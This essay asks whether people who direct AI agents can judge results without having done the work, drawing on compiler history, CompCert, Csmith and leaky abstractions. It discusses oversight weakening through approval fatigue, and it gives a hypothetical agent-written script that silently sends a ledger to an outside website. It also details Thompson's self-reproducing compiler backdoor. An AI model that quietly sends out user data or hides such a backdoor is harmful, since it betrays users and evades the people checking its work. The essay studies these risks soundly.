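# Whether good abstraction layers let goal-setters stay competent without execution experience

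## What does it mean to direct work through an abstraction layer?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a stated goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. A person who hands work to an agent becomes a goal-setter, someone who decides what the work should achieve and judges the result but does none of the work. Some fear that good judgement about goals comes from doing the work and will fade in people who stop. Others answer that people have always used abstraction layers to direct work they cannot do. An abstraction layer is a simplified way of using a system that hides how the system works.

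The dispute matters now because, as agents run longer and more complicated chains of actions, it becomes "impossible for humans to approve each action", according to Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They would have people decide only at set points, depending on how risky and how reversible an action is. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents act at superhuman speed and scale, sometimes alongside subagents, and that oversight tight enough to work can remove much of an agent's value. Asking for more approvals doesn't help, because reviewers get worse when requests come too often or under time pressure, as *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe users who stop paying close attention to what they approve.

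An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) applies this idea to military command. Approving every intermediate step gives up the speed that makes AI attractive, but waiting until the last step is too late because the algorithms have already positioned forces and ranked targets. The piece therefore proposes putting the commander's intent into the software beforehand, which leaves the human with little to do beyond setting the goal.

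That is the extreme case and not yet the norm. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists several other roles a person can have: approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching a stream of actions, inspecting the finished product, or investigating an incident. Each gives a different view of the work, and someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value that the agent later passes to a tool. Casper and colleagues also report measurements by the AI company Anthropic which suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt their agents more often. Still, the trend is towards fewer human decisions per unit of work, made further from the details.

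*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, warns of a future in which the human is "able to delegate, but not accurately judge the outcome". This could happen if people who know the work lose their skill through disuse, or if juniors never acquire it. In many fields, people become experts by repeating narrow tasks, and agents are likely to take over those tasks first.

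The second of these is worse, because it would not show up for years. Lisanne Bainbridge saw it in industrial automation in 1983. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes her warning that automated systems supervised by former manual operators were "riding on their skills", and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. If she was right, the good performance of today's supervisors is weak evidence that future ones will perform well.

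### The counterargument, premise by premise

The reply to this fear needs two more terms. An interface is the part of a layer the user meets: the instructions it accepts and the reports it returns. Execution experience means having done the kind of work that one now directs. The argument then runs:

1. People routinely direct work they cannot do.
2. Interfaces make this possible.
3. AI agents are another such interface.
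4. So goal-setters can stay competent without execution experience.

People routinely direct work they cannot do. Programmers rely on compilers (the programs that turn their code into machine instructions) without being able to write one, and executives make decisions from reports on operations they could not run. These examples show that the practice is common, but not that people do it well. Some people who direct work have also done it themselves, such as a hospital director who trained as a surgeon, so they are not examples of directing without experience. The most relevant evidence compares leaders who once practised the trade with leaders who never did.

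Crediting interfaces with this competence is a stronger claim. The executive may read the accounts well because she once worked on the shop floor, in which case the interface depends on her experience. The track records of compilers and company accounts can test the claim, as can cases where hidden details come through anyway. The programmer Joel Spolsky proposed as a law that this happens to some degree in every non-trivial abstraction.

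The argument depends most on the claim that AI agents are another such interface, which is also the claim with the least history behind it. Settling it would take a close comparison of agents with compilers, trials of people directing agents in fields they don't know, and the record of what agents get wrong and who notices. Tomašev and colleagues give one reason for doubt. They rank tasks by how hard and expensive it is to validate the outcome. When checking is easy, as with a mathematical proof or formally verified code, one can delegate without trusting whoever does the work. Open-ended research is at the other extreme and requires either a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight. People use compilers for easily checked tasks but give agents both kinds.

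Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because "competent" covers several abilities, and an interface might support one but not another.

### A client and a builder

A woman wants an extra room on the back of her house. She cannot lay bricks or work out how thick a beam must be, so she hires a builder. The builder's firm is her abstraction layer. Its interface is the drawings she signs, the changes she asks for, the invoices, the weekly progress report and what she can see when she walks round the site.

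*Hints for Computer System Design*, by the computer scientist Butler Lampson, defines an interface between two programs more exactly, as the set of assumptions that each programmer needs to make about the other's program to show that his own is correct. The client and the builder make such assumptions too. She assumes that the wall will carry the roof, and he assumes that she owns the land he is about to dig up. Lampson thought defining interfaces was the most important part of system design, and usually the most difficult.

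Her specification is a set of requirements that anyone can check the finished room against: twenty square metres, warm enough to sit in during January, and able to pass the building inspection. "A nice bright room" is only a wish until it is specific enough for someone to tell whether the finished room meets it.

Suppose a builder adding a room finds soft clay where the foundations should go. This is a leak, meaning that a detail the layer hides affects the result, and the user must know about it to act well. The client now has to learn enough about soil to choose between deeper, much more expensive foundations and a smaller room. An honest builder handles the leak well by phoning her about the clay. A silent failure is worse, because it is a leak that produces a wrong result without any sign the user would notice. If a labourer leaves out the insulation and plasters over the gap, the room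 looks fine in summer but will lose heat in winter.

Someone with execution experience would have asked to see the wall before it was plastered. Most clients have no such experience, yet most extensions stay up. But besides the interface, clients can rely on a building inspector, the builder's previous customers and, in the last resort, the courts. The premise that interfaces make direction possible leaves these out, and some of the success that seems to come from a good interface may be due to them.

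### Three parts of a goal-setter's competence

The client can go wrong in three quite different ways. She can build a room that nobody will use, or one that her budget could never cover. She can want the right room and describe it badly, asking for as much glass as possible and getting an oven. Or she can accept a room with damp in the walls. A competent goal-setter therefore has to

- choose goals that are worthwhile and feasible,
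- state them so that someone else can carry them out, and
- notice when the result is wrong.

These abilities draw on different knowledge, so a person can have some without the others. Whether the room is worth having depends on how the family lives, and a bricklayer has no special insight into that. Judging whether it is feasible requires knowing what is difficult, which people usually learn by trying the work or talking to those who have. Stating a goal well requires knowing which details a stranger would guess wrong. Noticing a fault requires some idea of what a sound result looks like and where faults tend to be missed.

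Much of the worry about AI agents is that the people overseeing them will fail to notice problems. Mitchell and colleagues revive what Bainbridge called an irony of automation, that the more the machine can do, the more the operator's skill and awareness decay, which leaves the operator least prepared when it matters most. They collect evidence on reduced vigilance, overreliance and weakened critical thinking, but much less on whether people come to choose worse goals. Their evidence also complicates the idea that execution experience is the cure. They cite work on experienced developers who could have done the job themselves, but who still took an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests.

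Delegation may even help people choose goals. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that handing tasks to a machine can free up a decision-maker's judgement, so that a loss of technical skill might turn into a gain in humanistic skills such as judgement. This is a hope about how people will use the time, and the paper concedes that nothing is certain to protect a narrow skill that always gets delegated first.

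### Knowing the problem without knowing the trade

An accountant who cannot program might ask an AI agent for a script to match a year of bank payments to a year of invoices. She then has a script that she could not have written and cannot read.

She does have domain expertise, meaning that she understands the problem the work is meant to solve, which a person can do without having the skill to carry the work out. She knows that a refund should reduce a customer's balance and that some customers pay three invoices with one transfer. So she can write a decent specification that requires every payment to match one or more invoices or appear on a list of exceptions, and the totals to agree with the bank statement to the penny. She can check all of that without opening the code.

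Suppose the script matches payments by amount alone. Two customers each owe 400 pounds, only one pays, and the script clears the wrong invoice. The totals still agree, but the accountant will catch the error if she thinks to check individual balances, an idea that comes from accountancy rather than programming. Now suppose the script instead sends the whole ledger to an outside website to convert the dates. Every balance is right, so even an expert check of the output would not reveal the problem. She would have to know that scripts can do such things and ask whether this one does.

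So domain expertise can replace the skill of execution over a wide range, though not all of it, and this supports the counterargument. But the accountant very probably built her expertise by spending her first years matching payments to invoices by hand. Her example shows that someone can direct programming without having programmed, but not that someone can direct accounting without having done any. If agents take over the matching too, her successor will need some other way to learn what a suspicious ledger looks like. Tomašev and colleagues have the same worry about juniors, and the usual examples of successful delegation don't address it.

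### Whitehead and Hardwig

The idea that it is good not to think about most of what we do is much older than computing. In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), A. N. Whitehead attacked the copy-book advice that people should cultivate the habit of thinking about what they are doing. Civilization advances, he wrote, by "extending the number of important operations which we can perform without thinking about them". He compared thought to a cavalry charge, which needs fresh horses and should be made only at decisive moments. He was writing about how good notation lets us take steps in reasoning almost mechanically, by eye, and frees the brain for harder problems. *A review of Alfred North Whitehead's "Introduction to Mathematics"* (2024) interprets Whitehead's sentence about civilization as a prediction of automation.

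Whitehead may be right, but his argument gives goal-setters only limited support. His mathematician still performs the operation. She moves a term across the equals sign without thinking, and if the answer looks odd, she can go back through the step carefully. A goal-setter who never learned the work cannot do this. Whitehead gives a good reason to save attention for the decisive moments, but he doesn't explain how someone who has never done the work would recognise one.

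A layperson often believes a claim because he has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) argues that this belief is rational even if the layperson has not done the inquiry, could never do it, cannot assess the expert's evidence and would not understand it. The alternative is to call a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture irrational. Experts rely on other experts in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics article with 99 authors, whose team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the article came about, and none of them could have made the revisions to theory that the result might call for.

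If physicists can publish on these terms, a client can surely hire a builder on them. But Hardwig acknowledges that a layman has only limited ways to check an expert. He can expose a few of the more obvious quacks by asking the right questions. He can ask other experts about the first, but then he depends on them too. He can raise an objection, but only an expert can judge whether it is a good one. He may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert he suspects of bias or bad faith, and Hardwig thinks such suspicions matter more for laymen than for colleagues, who can test the argument itself. Shevchenko (2024), in *On epistemic dependence*, adds that accepting such dependence uncritically may open a gap between knowledge and understanding. The client can know on her builder's word that the beam will hold, but since she doesn't understand why, she can't tell whether it will still hold if she moves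 the door. Such questions come up all the time in choosing feasible goals.

Hardwig argues that a chain of trust can be any length but must end with someone who has the evidence. Of the conditions in his argument, this one matters most once machines do the work. In nearly all the familiar cases of directing work one cannot do, the goal-setter lacks execution experience but someone else in the chain has it. For example, people write the compilers that programmers use, and people count the stock that appears in a company's accounts.

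## Why can programmers rely on compilers they could not write?

A processor can carry out only very small steps, such as copying a number from memory, adding two numbers or jumping to another instruction. A compiler translates source code, which programmers write in a more readable language, into machine code, which is a long list of those steps. Nearly all programmers run the machine code without looking at it, which makes compilers probably the best example of an interface substituting for execution experience.

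### How FORTRAN won over the sceptics

Before 1954 almost everyone programmed in machine code or assembly language, which gives the machine's instructions short names but still makes the programmer write out each one. John Backus led the IBM team that built the compiler for FORTRAN, a language for scientific calculation. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) recalls that programmers saw their work as a creative art and thought nobody could automate writing efficient programs.

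They had good reasons. Earlier "automatic programming" systems had slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten. Some promoters had also claimed that their systems had an almost human ability to understand what users needed, when the systems were clumsy and full of exceptions.

Programming by hand was expensive. A computing centre's programmers cost at least as much as its computer, and debugging took a quarter to a half of the computer's time. Backus estimated that programming and debugging made up as much as three quarters of the cost of running a computer, and that the share would rise as computers got cheaper.

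IBM's new machine, the 704, made the problem harder. Older computers spent most of their time on slow routines for floating-point arithmetic (calculations with fractional numbers), so a little time wasted by automatic programming was hardly noticeable. The 704 had circuits that did this arithmetic about ten times faster, which would make any wasted time obvious. Backus's team believed that people might well refuse to use FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones. So they treated the design of the language as the easy part and spent their effort on the translator.

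The FORTRAN team had to decide how the compiler would find a number in a table. Suppose a program refers to A(I,J), the entry in row I and column J of table A. The simplest method calculates the entry's address in memory from scratch each time, which requires a multiplication. A good programmer stepping through the table would instead add the fixed distance between one entry and the next, which is faster. The compiler did the same whenever I and J were controlled by a DO statement, FORTRAN's instruction for repeating code. It also moved calculations out of loops when it could. The team was often astonished to see it make efficient rearrangements that they would not have thought of, but whoever had written the relevant part of the compiler could explain what it had done.

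When Backus and two colleagues described their plans for FORTRAN to customers in late 1954 and early 1955, most were sceptical. The compiler was supposed to take about six months but reached customers only in April 1957. The team's prediction that FORTRAN would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging" was far too optimistic. Customers reported bugs by telegram, mail and telephone until late that summer, and the team sent corrections to every installation.

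Even so, programmers adopted FORTRAN quickly. An April 1958 survey of 26 sites with a 704 found that over half of them used FORTRAN for more than half of their problems. By that autumn, some 60 sites had about 66 of the machines, and FORTRAN was producing more than half of their machine instructions.

Adoption figures don't prove that a tool is reliable, but many of these early users could judge the compiler well because they had written machine instructions themselves and could compare its work with their own. IBM also sent each site a complete listing of the compiler, four or five inches thick. Loukides (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, describes assembly as the "court of last resort" then for finding out why a program didn't work. The first generation's trust therefore depended partly on experience of working at the lower layer. According to Loukides, very few programmers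 need to know assembly now. Their trust must rest on something else.

### What a compiler has to preserve

A compiler is meant to produce a program that behaves as the source code should under the rules of the language. Computer scientists call this semantic preservation. CompCert's *Context and motivations*, which describes a C compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, defines it exactly. If the compiler produces code without reporting an error, the code's observable behaviour must be one of the source's possible observable behaviours.

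"Observable" covers nearly everything the user or the outside world can see: whether the program stops, whether it stops normally or on an error, and all its input and output. It doesn't cover running time or memory use, so this guarantee doesn't ensure that a program that has to react within ten milliseconds will do so.

The phrase "one of" is there because C sometimes leaves a choice open, such as which part of an expression to work out first. Xavier Leroy, who led the work on CompCert, gives the mathematics in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009). Let S be the source program, C the compiled program and B a behaviour, and write S ⇓ B for "S can run with behaviour B". The strictest rule would give S and C exactly the same behaviours, but that would forbid the compiler from making any choices. Leroy therefore relaxes it to:

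S is safe ⇒ for every B, (C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B)

A program is safe if it can never do something undefined, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of a table. The compiled version of a safe program can do only what the source allows.

Suppose a program reads two numbers, n and m, from the user. It loops 1,000 times, adding 12 × n to a running total each time. It then divides the total by m and stores the result, which is never used. Then it prints the total, which is 60,000 if n is 5.

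An optimiser, the part of a compiler that makes programs faster, could calculate 12 × n once instead of 1,000 times, or replace the loop with a single multiplication, 12,000 × n. It could also delete the division, since nothing depends on the result. But the program must still read both numbers and print 60,000.

If the user types zero for m, the source program divides by zero and may crash, while the optimised program prints the total without reporting an error. Leroy's rule permits this because the source program is not safe.

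Leroy also shows that if a programmer proves that her source code satisfies a specification of its behaviour, semantic preservation ensures that the compiled code satisfies it too. She can therefore do all her checking in the language she knows. The client with the builder in her garden has no comparable guarantee.

### Why people believe the promise

Most compilers come with no proof of correctness, so programmers need other reasons to trust them, such as a written language standard. Early compilers each had their own quirks and extensions, and Loukides says people wrote standards because programs needed to behave the same way on different machines. A standard also gives programmers and compiler developers something to check a result against when they disagree. Loukides thinks that if a C program does something odd today, the cause is much more likely to be a programmer misunderstanding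 an obscure part of the language than a compiler bug.

Programmers can also rely on compilers because their output is repeatable. If the same source code produced a different program every day, yesterday's tests would be little evidence that today's program works, and developers would struggle to track down bugs that users reported. Loukides sees a lack of repeatability as the main reason a prompt to a language model could not yet replace source code.

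Programmers can also rely on a popular compiler because it translates a huge amount of code for a huge number of other people. Somebody else has often met a bug first, and one repair fixes it for everyone. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives some evidence of this. At least eight times, application developers independently ran into a wrong-code bug that the researchers had already reported. TCC, also mentioned in the study, is a small compiler that does very little optimisation, yet it had many more bugs than the heavily used compilers.

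Finally, developers keep large test suites, which are collections of programs with known correct results. Yang and colleagues found that these miss a lot.

### What random testing found

The researchers built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program does some calculations and prints a number that summarises its final state. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. They didn't need to know the right answer in advance, because compilers that follow the same standard must produce programs that print the same number. If two numbers differ, at least one compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers, the one whose number differs from the majority is usually wrong.

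The hard part was generating programs with only one correct result. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, for which it sets no requirements, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, for which the compiler may choose among several options. Two correct compilers could produce different results from a program that relied on any of these. Csmith therefore analyses each program while generating it and adds checks where needed.

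Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of these their highest priority, which means the bugs would hold up a release. Every compiler in the study, including several routinely used for safety-critical systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. For example, a version of GCC that shipped with the Ubuntu operating system miscompiled a tiny function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true.

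These wrong-code bugs are silent failures. The traditional remedy is to turn off the optimiser, but 11 of the wrong-code bugs in GCC and LLVM appeared even with optimisation off.

The researchers also compiled a million random programs with a series of GCC and LLVM versions. The newest GCC produced wrong code for about 0.0054% of them. LLVM's rate fell from 7.5% in its worst version to 0.0002% in its newest. Some of that improvement came from fixing bugs that Csmith had found, so LLVM may have improved less on other kinds of program. On the other hand, Csmith is designed to generate strange code, and most people's programs are closer to what the compiler developers have tested. For everyday software, CompCert's developers consider compiler bugs negligible next to the mistakes already in the source code, so programmers can rely on a compiler that is imperfect.

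The result for test suites is more troubling, because a fixed set of tests can look thorough and still miss bugs. The existing suites ran about three quarters of the lines of code in GCC and in Clang, the C compiler built on LLVM. Adding 10,000 random programs raised this by less than half a percentage point, yet random programs kept finding bugs that the suites had missed. The researchers' best guess is that counting lines is too crude, because many bugs depend on the route that a program takes through the compiler.

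### What CompCert proves

Leroy's answer was to prove the compiler correct. Researchers had published the first such proof, for a toy compiler, in 1967. CompCert applied the idea to a large subset of C and to processors used in aircraft. Its developers wrote the proof in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step.

By 2009 the CompCert development came to 42,000 lines and had taken about three person-years. The compiler's algorithms made up only 14% of it, while the correctness proof took up 76%. On a small set of test programs, the code CompCert produced ran on average only 12% slower than GCC's at the higher of the two optimisation settings that Leroy compared.

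Leroy could verify parts of the compiler indirectly. Compilers have the difficult job of deciding which values to keep in the processor's few registers, its fastest storage. Two values that the program needs at the same time must not share a register. Leroy found the usual method hard to prove correct, so he used unproved code to assign the registers and wrote a small, proven checker to inspect the result. If the checker finds a mistake, compilation stops. This gives as strong a guarantee as proving the assignment method itself. The approach depends on checking being much easier than doing, and Tomašev and colleagues look for the same property in tasks that can be safely delegated to an untrusted worker.

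The proof still leaves some things to trust. Leroy lists:

- the formal descriptions of C and of the processor's language, which could be wrong,
- the unverified parts of the compiler, which in 2009 included the parser (which reads the source text), the assembler and the linker,
- the software that turns the Coq version of CompCert into a program one can run, and
- Coq itself.

He worries least about Coq and thinks the formal descriptions may be the most delicate issue. A proof can only show that the compiler matches a description of C, so somebody still has to judge whether that description is right.

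Yang and colleagues used Csmith to test CompCert. They found six bugs in its unverified front end that made it silently produce wrong code. Two more bugs came from a missing limit in the description of the PowerPC processor, though the assembler caught these. In the proven middle of the compiler, they found none of the bugs they had seen there in every other compiler they tested. After six years of processor time, they could not find any wrong-code errors in the version then under development. These results are strong evidence that the proof made a difference.

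### Where compiler verification stands now

CompCert's developers have since extended the proof, with additions including a verified parser in 2014 and a verified type checker in 2015. They report in their overview that about 90% of the compiler's algorithms are proven, among them all the optimisations, but that assembling and linking remain outside the proof.

People now use CompCert in safety-critical systems. CompCert's news page reports that in March 2026 the compiler qualified for use in a computer on ATR 42/72 aircraft, the first time a manufacturer could count the use of a compiler towards the certification of critical flight software. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes its use in control systems for nuclear plants, whose developers strictly avoid any CompCert extension that lacks a proof. These users still have to trust what the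 proof doesn't cover. For example, *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) points out that the code CompCert generates has to follow the same conventions as libraries built by other compilers.

Such proofs may be getting easier to write. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, used an AI coding agent, Claude Code, to prove one step of another verified compiler, CertiCoq, correct. She guided the agent but wrote none of the proof herself. It produced about 7,800 lines in roughly 96 hours, whereas human experts had spent several months on a 5,300-line proof of a closely related step. The comparison somewhat favors the AI, since it had the human proof as a template. Rocq checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the agent, but people do have to read the statement of the theorem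 carefully.

*Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) also finds that language models are making verified compilers cheaper to build, but it reports no known fully verified compiler for any language that targets the Ethereum virtual machine, which runs programs that control digital money. It adds that most compiler correctness theorems don't cover interaction with arbitrary outside code.

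### When x + 1 is always greater than x

A compiler can also do exactly what it guarantees and still surprise the programmer. Computers commonly store a whole number in 32 bits, which makes the largest positive value 2,147,483,647. Suppose a programmer wants to know whether adding 1 to x would exceed this limit. She knows that on her processor the result would wrap round to a large negative number, so she has the program print a warning if x + 1 is not greater than x.

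In C, going over the limit with a signed integer (one that can be negative) is undefined behaviour, so the compiler may ignore that case. In every other case x + 1 is greater than x, so the optimiser can replace the test x + 1 > x with "true" and remove the warning. Yang and colleagues saw GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler do this, even though the same compilers computed the largest integer plus 1 as the most negative integer.

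*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) states that the compiler's correctness proof covers a program only if it runs without undefined behaviour. If the program does have undefined behaviour, the programmer can silently lose a warning she relied on without the compiler violating its guarantee. Yang and colleagues describe a more serious case at Google, where a routine code cleanup introduced an undefined operation and the compiler then turned a security check into an instruction that did nothing.

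Experience of machine code would probably not have helped the programmer, since her knowledge of the processor misled her. She needed to know a rule of C, but C's rules are hard to follow. Yang and colleagues looked at several libraries written specifically to make arithmetic safe, and found that some of the safety checks themselves used undefined operations. Language designers can remove some of these traps. For example, the version of C that Leroy verified defines what happens when a signed integer overflows.

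### Thompson's login bug

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, found a way to attack programmers who do everything right. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) starts from the fact that the C compiler is itself written in C, so each new version has to be compiled with an old one.

This lets a compiler carry information that no longer appears in its source code. Thompson's harmless example is "\v", the code for the vertical tab character. A developer first has to write in the compiler's source code that "\v" means character number 11. Once he has built a compiler from that code, he can replace the 11 with "\v" itself. The compiler he built will fill in the right number, and so will every later version.

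Thompson then did something less innocent:

1. He changed the compiler so that it would recognise the Unix login program and add a secret password to it.
2. He added a second change, so that the compiler would recognise its own source code and put both changes back in.
3. He compiled this version and installed it as the official compiler.
4. He removed both changes from the source code.

Anyone who reads the source of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong. If they rebuild the compiler from that source, the new compiler will contain both changes again. Thompson's moral was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same trick would work in an assembler or in hardware, where it would be even harder to detect.

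Unlike the bugs that Csmith found, Thompson's change is deliberate, and he designed it to survive inspection. Proving the compiler's source correct doesn't fully solve the problem, because another compiler still has to turn that source into a running program, which is the third item on Leroy's list. There are defences, and a note on an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture cites a doctoral dissertation that describes one, but hardly any programmers check for such an attack. They trust the people who make and distribute compilers, and Thompson thought this trust might matter more than any claim about the software. Hardwig described the same kind of trust among physicists.

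### The layer that programmers do know

Compilers support the counterargument, because generations of programmers have worked well without learning to write machine code. If competence required execution experience at every lower layer, modern software could hardly exist.

But programmers do have execution experience. They have spent years writing C or Python, running it and finding out why it fails. Loukides argues that they can fix their programs because they can read the source code and see exactly what it does "at a reasonable layer of abstraction". They lack experience only of the layer below. The programmer with the overflow test needed more practice in her own language, which a compiler could not have given her.

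FORTRAN also added a fairly thin layer, which removed some tedious parts of programming but left most of the work to the programmer. She no longer had to work out addresses, but she still had to say which calculation came first, when to repeat it and where to keep the answer. Backus later complained that FORTRAN and its successors still made people think the way the machine worked, one stored value at a time.

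A goal-setter is more like the programmer's customer than the programmer. An accountant who wants a script to match payments to invoices has no practice in Python or machine code. Customers do get good software without learning to program, but usually from someone who can read the source code. The compiler's reliability is little evidence of how they would manage without that person.

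## When does an abstraction leak?

Joel Spolsky, a programmer who later co-founded the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, thought surprises like the C programmer's vanished warning were unavoidable. He stated this as a law in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*, a 2002 post on his blog Joel on Software: "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky."

His main example is TCP, the set of rules computers use to send web pages and email reliably. TCP runs on top of IP, a cruder system that sends data in packets and may lose them, garble them or deliver them out of order. Computers using TCP check what arrives, resend what doesn't and put everything back in order, so someone reading an email doesn't notice if half the packets went missing. But if her network cable is cut, no packets get through and TCP can't help. If her connection is overloaded, everything arrives intact but very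 slowly.

Spolsky's database example is closer to goal-setting. In SQL, a language for querying databases, a programmer describes the data she wants and the database works out how to find it. Suppose she asks for records in which a equals b and b equals c. Adding the condition that a equals c can't change the result, because it follows from the other two, but some databases run the query dramatically faster with it. Spolsky reports that other pairs of equivalent queries differ in speed by a factor of thousands. To write a fast query, the programmer therefore has to study how the database finds records, which SQL was supposed to make unnecessary.

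Joel Spolsky concluded that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning". He also thought leaks explained why, whenever a new code-writing tool appears, people advise learning to do the job by hand first. If he was right, that weakens the argument that good abstraction layers let goal-setters stay competent without execution experience.

But his examples don't show quite that much. The woman with the snake needs to know that there is a cable, which she can know without ever having written networking software. The database programmer needs to be able to read a query plan, which is harder, but she doesn't need to practise searching the records by hand. Users do need some knowledge of what a layer hides, but they can get it from a manual, a colleague or a good error message as well as from experience. How much they need depends on how often the layer leaks and how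 much harm each leak does, and Spolsky's law doesn't specify either.

### Can anything count against the law?

A former Microsoft Office developer points out in a HackerNoon essay that the law of leaky abstractions is hard to disprove, because a defender can dismiss any counterexample as trivial and the phrase "to some degree" is broad. The developer still accepts the basic principle and adds an example from Excel. After saving a file to a certain kind of remote server, one version of Excel downloaded the whole file again just to find out when it had been saved, because the programmers had used a command that was fast for files on the user's own disk.

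Jeff Atwood, Stack Overflow's other founder, calls the law "overly dogmatic" in *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions*, a post on his blog Coding Horror, and offers big-integer libraries as a counterexample. A processor handles whole numbers only up to a fixed size. A big-integer library lets a program calculate with much longer ones by splitting them into pieces, and the answers are the same however the processor multiplies.

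If the library promises only correct answers, Atwood is right, and arithmetic on thousand-digit numbers is not trivial. But multiplying two numbers with a million digits takes far longer than multiplying two with ten, and a long enough number will fill the computer's memory. CompCert's definition of correct behaviour also leaves out time and memory. An accountant adding up invoices would never notice these limits, but they would be a main concern for a mathematician searching for huge primes. We can test the law only after specifying what a layer promises and what the user needs from it, and for some users of some layers it is false.

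Atwood thinks Spolsky's law is essentially true but misses the point, and he gives his own example of a leak. Stack Overflow used a tool that let its programmers write database queries in their ordinary programming language. A query for the 48 most recent questions took 827 milliseconds. Fetching only the ID numbers of those questions took 260 milliseconds, and fetching the full questions by number took another 3 milliseconds each, for a total of 404. Atwood could not see why one of two seemingly identical requests should take twice as long. He concludes that programmers have to know what the database is doing, which is more or less what Spolsky said. Still, he kept using the tool because he was better off with it.

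### A spreadsheet made of windows

A decade before Spolsky, Gregor Kiczales, a computer scientist at Xerox PARC, explained why so many leaks concern speed. In *Towards a new model of abstraction in software engineering* (1992), he objected that the usual techniques force a layer's builder to make every decision about how the layer works, including some that its users could make better.

In a conference talk, Kiczales (1994) gives the example of building a spreadsheet. A window system lets a program put boxes on the screen for people to click and type in. A spreadsheet is a grid of such boxes, so the obvious way to build one is to open a hundred small windows. This will probably be too slow to work. People who build window systems have to choose between heavy windows, which each store a lot of information about themselves, and light ones. They almost always choose heavy windows, which are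 fine for a program that opens only a few. Kiczales calls such a choice a mapping dilemma. Any option will suit some users and not others, and the choice affects them even when the abstraction hides it.

The spreadsheet programmer therefore rebuilds part of the window system by opening one big window, drawing lines across it and working out which cell the user has clicked. Kiczales calls these duplicates "hematomas" and reports that code for coping with such conflicts made up 35% of one major database vendor's products. He had the same problem when he implemented the programming language CLOS. He could have written it in 10 to 20 pages, but making it fast took about 350.

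With better documentation, the spreadsheet programmer would have known exactly why her spreadsheet was slow, but that wouldn't have helped her fix it. Kiczales proposed adding a second interface to the everyday one, through which users can adjust how the layer works. For example, when a computer runs short of memory, it moves some data to disk, usually whatever has gone unused for longest. Some database programs would run faster if the computer moved the most recently used data instead. The Mach operating system let a program take part in this decision for its own regions of memory and leave everything else alone.

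This gives users control over the work without making them do it. But they still have to know that a rule exists and that it is wrong for their purpose, so the remedy helps experienced users most. Kiczales acknowledged that a second interface brings back some of the complexity the layer was meant to remove, and wanted good defaults so that people would have to change as little as possible. The HackerNoon essay also warns that outsiders who reach into a lower layer can break assumptions the rest of the system depends on, slow the system down for everyone, and make it hard for its developers to change anything later.

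### What a hidden detail costs

A little decision theory gives an exact condition for when hiding something does harm. Let s be the true state of affairs, including the hidden details, and let z be what the interface reports. Let u(a,s) be the payoff from taking action a in state s. Someone who sees s can choose the best action every time. Someone who sees only z must choose the action that does best on average across all the states that might lie behind that report. The loss from seeing only z is

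E[max over a of u(a,s)] − E[max over a of E(u(a,s) given z)]

where E means the average, weighted by probability. The loss is never negative, because a person who sees everything can always ignore the extra information. It is zero when, behind each report, there is one action that is best whatever the hidden details turn out to be.

Suppose a factory manager has to decide each morning how hard to run a machine. The machine is sound with probability 0.8 and worn with probability 0.2. Running it normally yields 6 in either case. Running it hard yields 10 if it is sound, but a worn machine breaks and yields −30.

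If the manager can see wear, she pushes the machine when it is sound and runs it normally when it is worn. On average she makes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 a day. If her interface hides wear, she has to make the same choice every day. Pushing would average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2, so she runs the machine normally and makes 6, which is 3.2 a day less than she would make if she could see wear.

Hiding a detail causes a loss only if knowing it would change the decision. Suppose now that pushing a worn machine yielded 7 instead of −30. She would push the machine whether or not it was worn, so the loss would be zero, even though the interface would hide as much as before.

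For the same reason, showing the manager more doesn't necessarily help. If the factory added the room temperature and the operator's name to the report, and neither had anything to do with wear, she would still lose 3.2. Even a warning light that comes on for half of the worn machines and never for a sound one would be useless. When the light is off, one machine in nine is still worn, and pushing yields about 5.6 on average, less than the 6 from running normally. She should therefore run the machine normally whether the light is on or off. The light helps only if it catches more than five ninths of the worn machines.

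The formula also assumes that the manager knows the odds. A novice who has never heard of wear and thinks every machine is sound would push the machine every day and make 2 on average, which is 7.2 less than someone who sees everything. Telling her that one machine in five is worn, and what happens if she pushes a worn one, would recover 4 of the 7.2. She can understand this without having run a machine, although the person who tells her may well have learned it by running one. Only a better interface can recover the other 3.2.

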